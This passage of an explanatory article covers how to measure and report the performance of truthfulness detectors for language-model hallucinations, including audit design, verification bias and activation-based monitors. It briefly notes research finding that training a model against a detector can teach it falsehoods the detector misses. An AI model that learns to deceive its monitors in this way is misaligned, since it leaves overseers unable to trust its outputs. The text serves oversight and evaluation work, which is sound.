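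Selective checking does more damage when developers also retrain on the results. Suppose reviewers check every output flagged by the detector that catches 95% of blatant hallucinations and 25% of subtle ones, and flags 10% of true outputs. The developer then trains a new detector, labeling the confirmed hallucinations "false" and everything else "true". As in the earlier examples, the new detector can distinguish between blatant hallucinations, subtle hallucinations and true outputs, but not between outputs within the same group.

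Reviewers confirmed 95% of the blatant hallucinations, so the new detector gives that group a score of 0.95. Subtle ones score 0.25, and true outputs score 0 because reviewers have cleared the false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, these are the results for the first batch of 10,000 outputs and for the next batch, which has the same composition:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 |
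| Confirmed false | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 60% | 100% |
| Share of all outputs confirmed false | 12% | 10% |
| True recall | 60% | 50% |

The detector now misses every subtle hallucination, but everything the developer can see has improved. Reviewers have half as much work, every flag is right, and the language model seems to hallucinate less. Further retraining won't help, because no reviewer will see a subtle hallucination again.

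A standing random audit breaks the loop. If reviewers also check a random 200 of the 8,000 unflagged outputs in the first batch, they will find about 20 hallucinations, of which 19 are subtle. It is better to train only on checked outputs and give each audited one a weight of 40. The 19 then count as about 750 subtle hallucinations, and no subtle hallucinations in the training set are labeled "true". Adding the audit labels while keeping the unchecked outputs in the training set as "true" would raise the score of subtle hallucinations only from 0.25 to 0.27.

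A probe could easily memorize 19 examples, so collecting enough may take several batches. The developer should also reserve part of each audit for measuring recall, since recall measured on outputs the detector trained on will be too high. The audit adds 200 checks to the original 2,000 and has to continue after the detector improves, because new kinds of hallucination can appear whenever the language model or its users change.

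More training data of a familiar kind does little to help a detector recognize other kinds of misbehavior. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 153,581 examples, hoping that known and easily constructed misbehavior would teach it to recognize less obvious kinds. The model improved mostly on misbehavior similar to the training examples.

Developers can also use a detector's scores to train the language model. Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that this can make the model more truthful but can also teach it to produce falsehoods that the detector misses.

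### How much weight a detector can bear

Developers have a growing reason to want detectors that read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a concern at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective for finding problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read activations could still work in such cases.

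Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools are more elaborate than a linear probe and are used to detect misaligned behavior as well as falsehood, so this judgment doesn't transfer directly to truthfulness detectors. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

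A truthfulness detector with 80% recall can still be useful as one of several checks. Reviewers can use it to choose which outputs to read, since two thirds of the outputs it flags are false, compared with one fifth of all outputs. It can't justify skipping review of the outputs it passes, because 5% of those are false, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on what people use the outputs for.

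### What to report

Anyone who relies on a detector needs to know how its developer arrived at the performance figures. Suppose reviewers check all 2,400 flagged outputs and 400 random unflagged ones, and find 21 hallucinations among the 400. A useful report would cover:

- How outputs were chosen for checking. Here, every flagged output had a 100% chance and every unflagged one a 5.3% chance. The report should name any outputs that had no chance, such as those in a language no reviewer reads, and give the version of the detector and its threshold.
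- π with its interval. The 21 hallucinations stand for 399, so π is 0.20, with a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.22. The report should also say which model, which prompts and which dates the figure covers.
- The judge's error rates, if a judge supplied any labels. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate should appear separately, along with the judge's model and prompt. Verification bias affects these rates as well, so they should come from randomly chosen outputs or use the checking probabilities as weights. Separate rates for different topics or kinds of error would help to show whether the judge's mistakes cluster.
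- Recall on a random audit, with the number of missed hallucinations behind it. Here recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 86%, based on 21 misses. If an audit finds no misses, the report should give a lower limit instead of claiming 100%. With 1,600 confirmed hallucinations and no misses among 100 random unflagged outputs, recall could still be as low as 88%.
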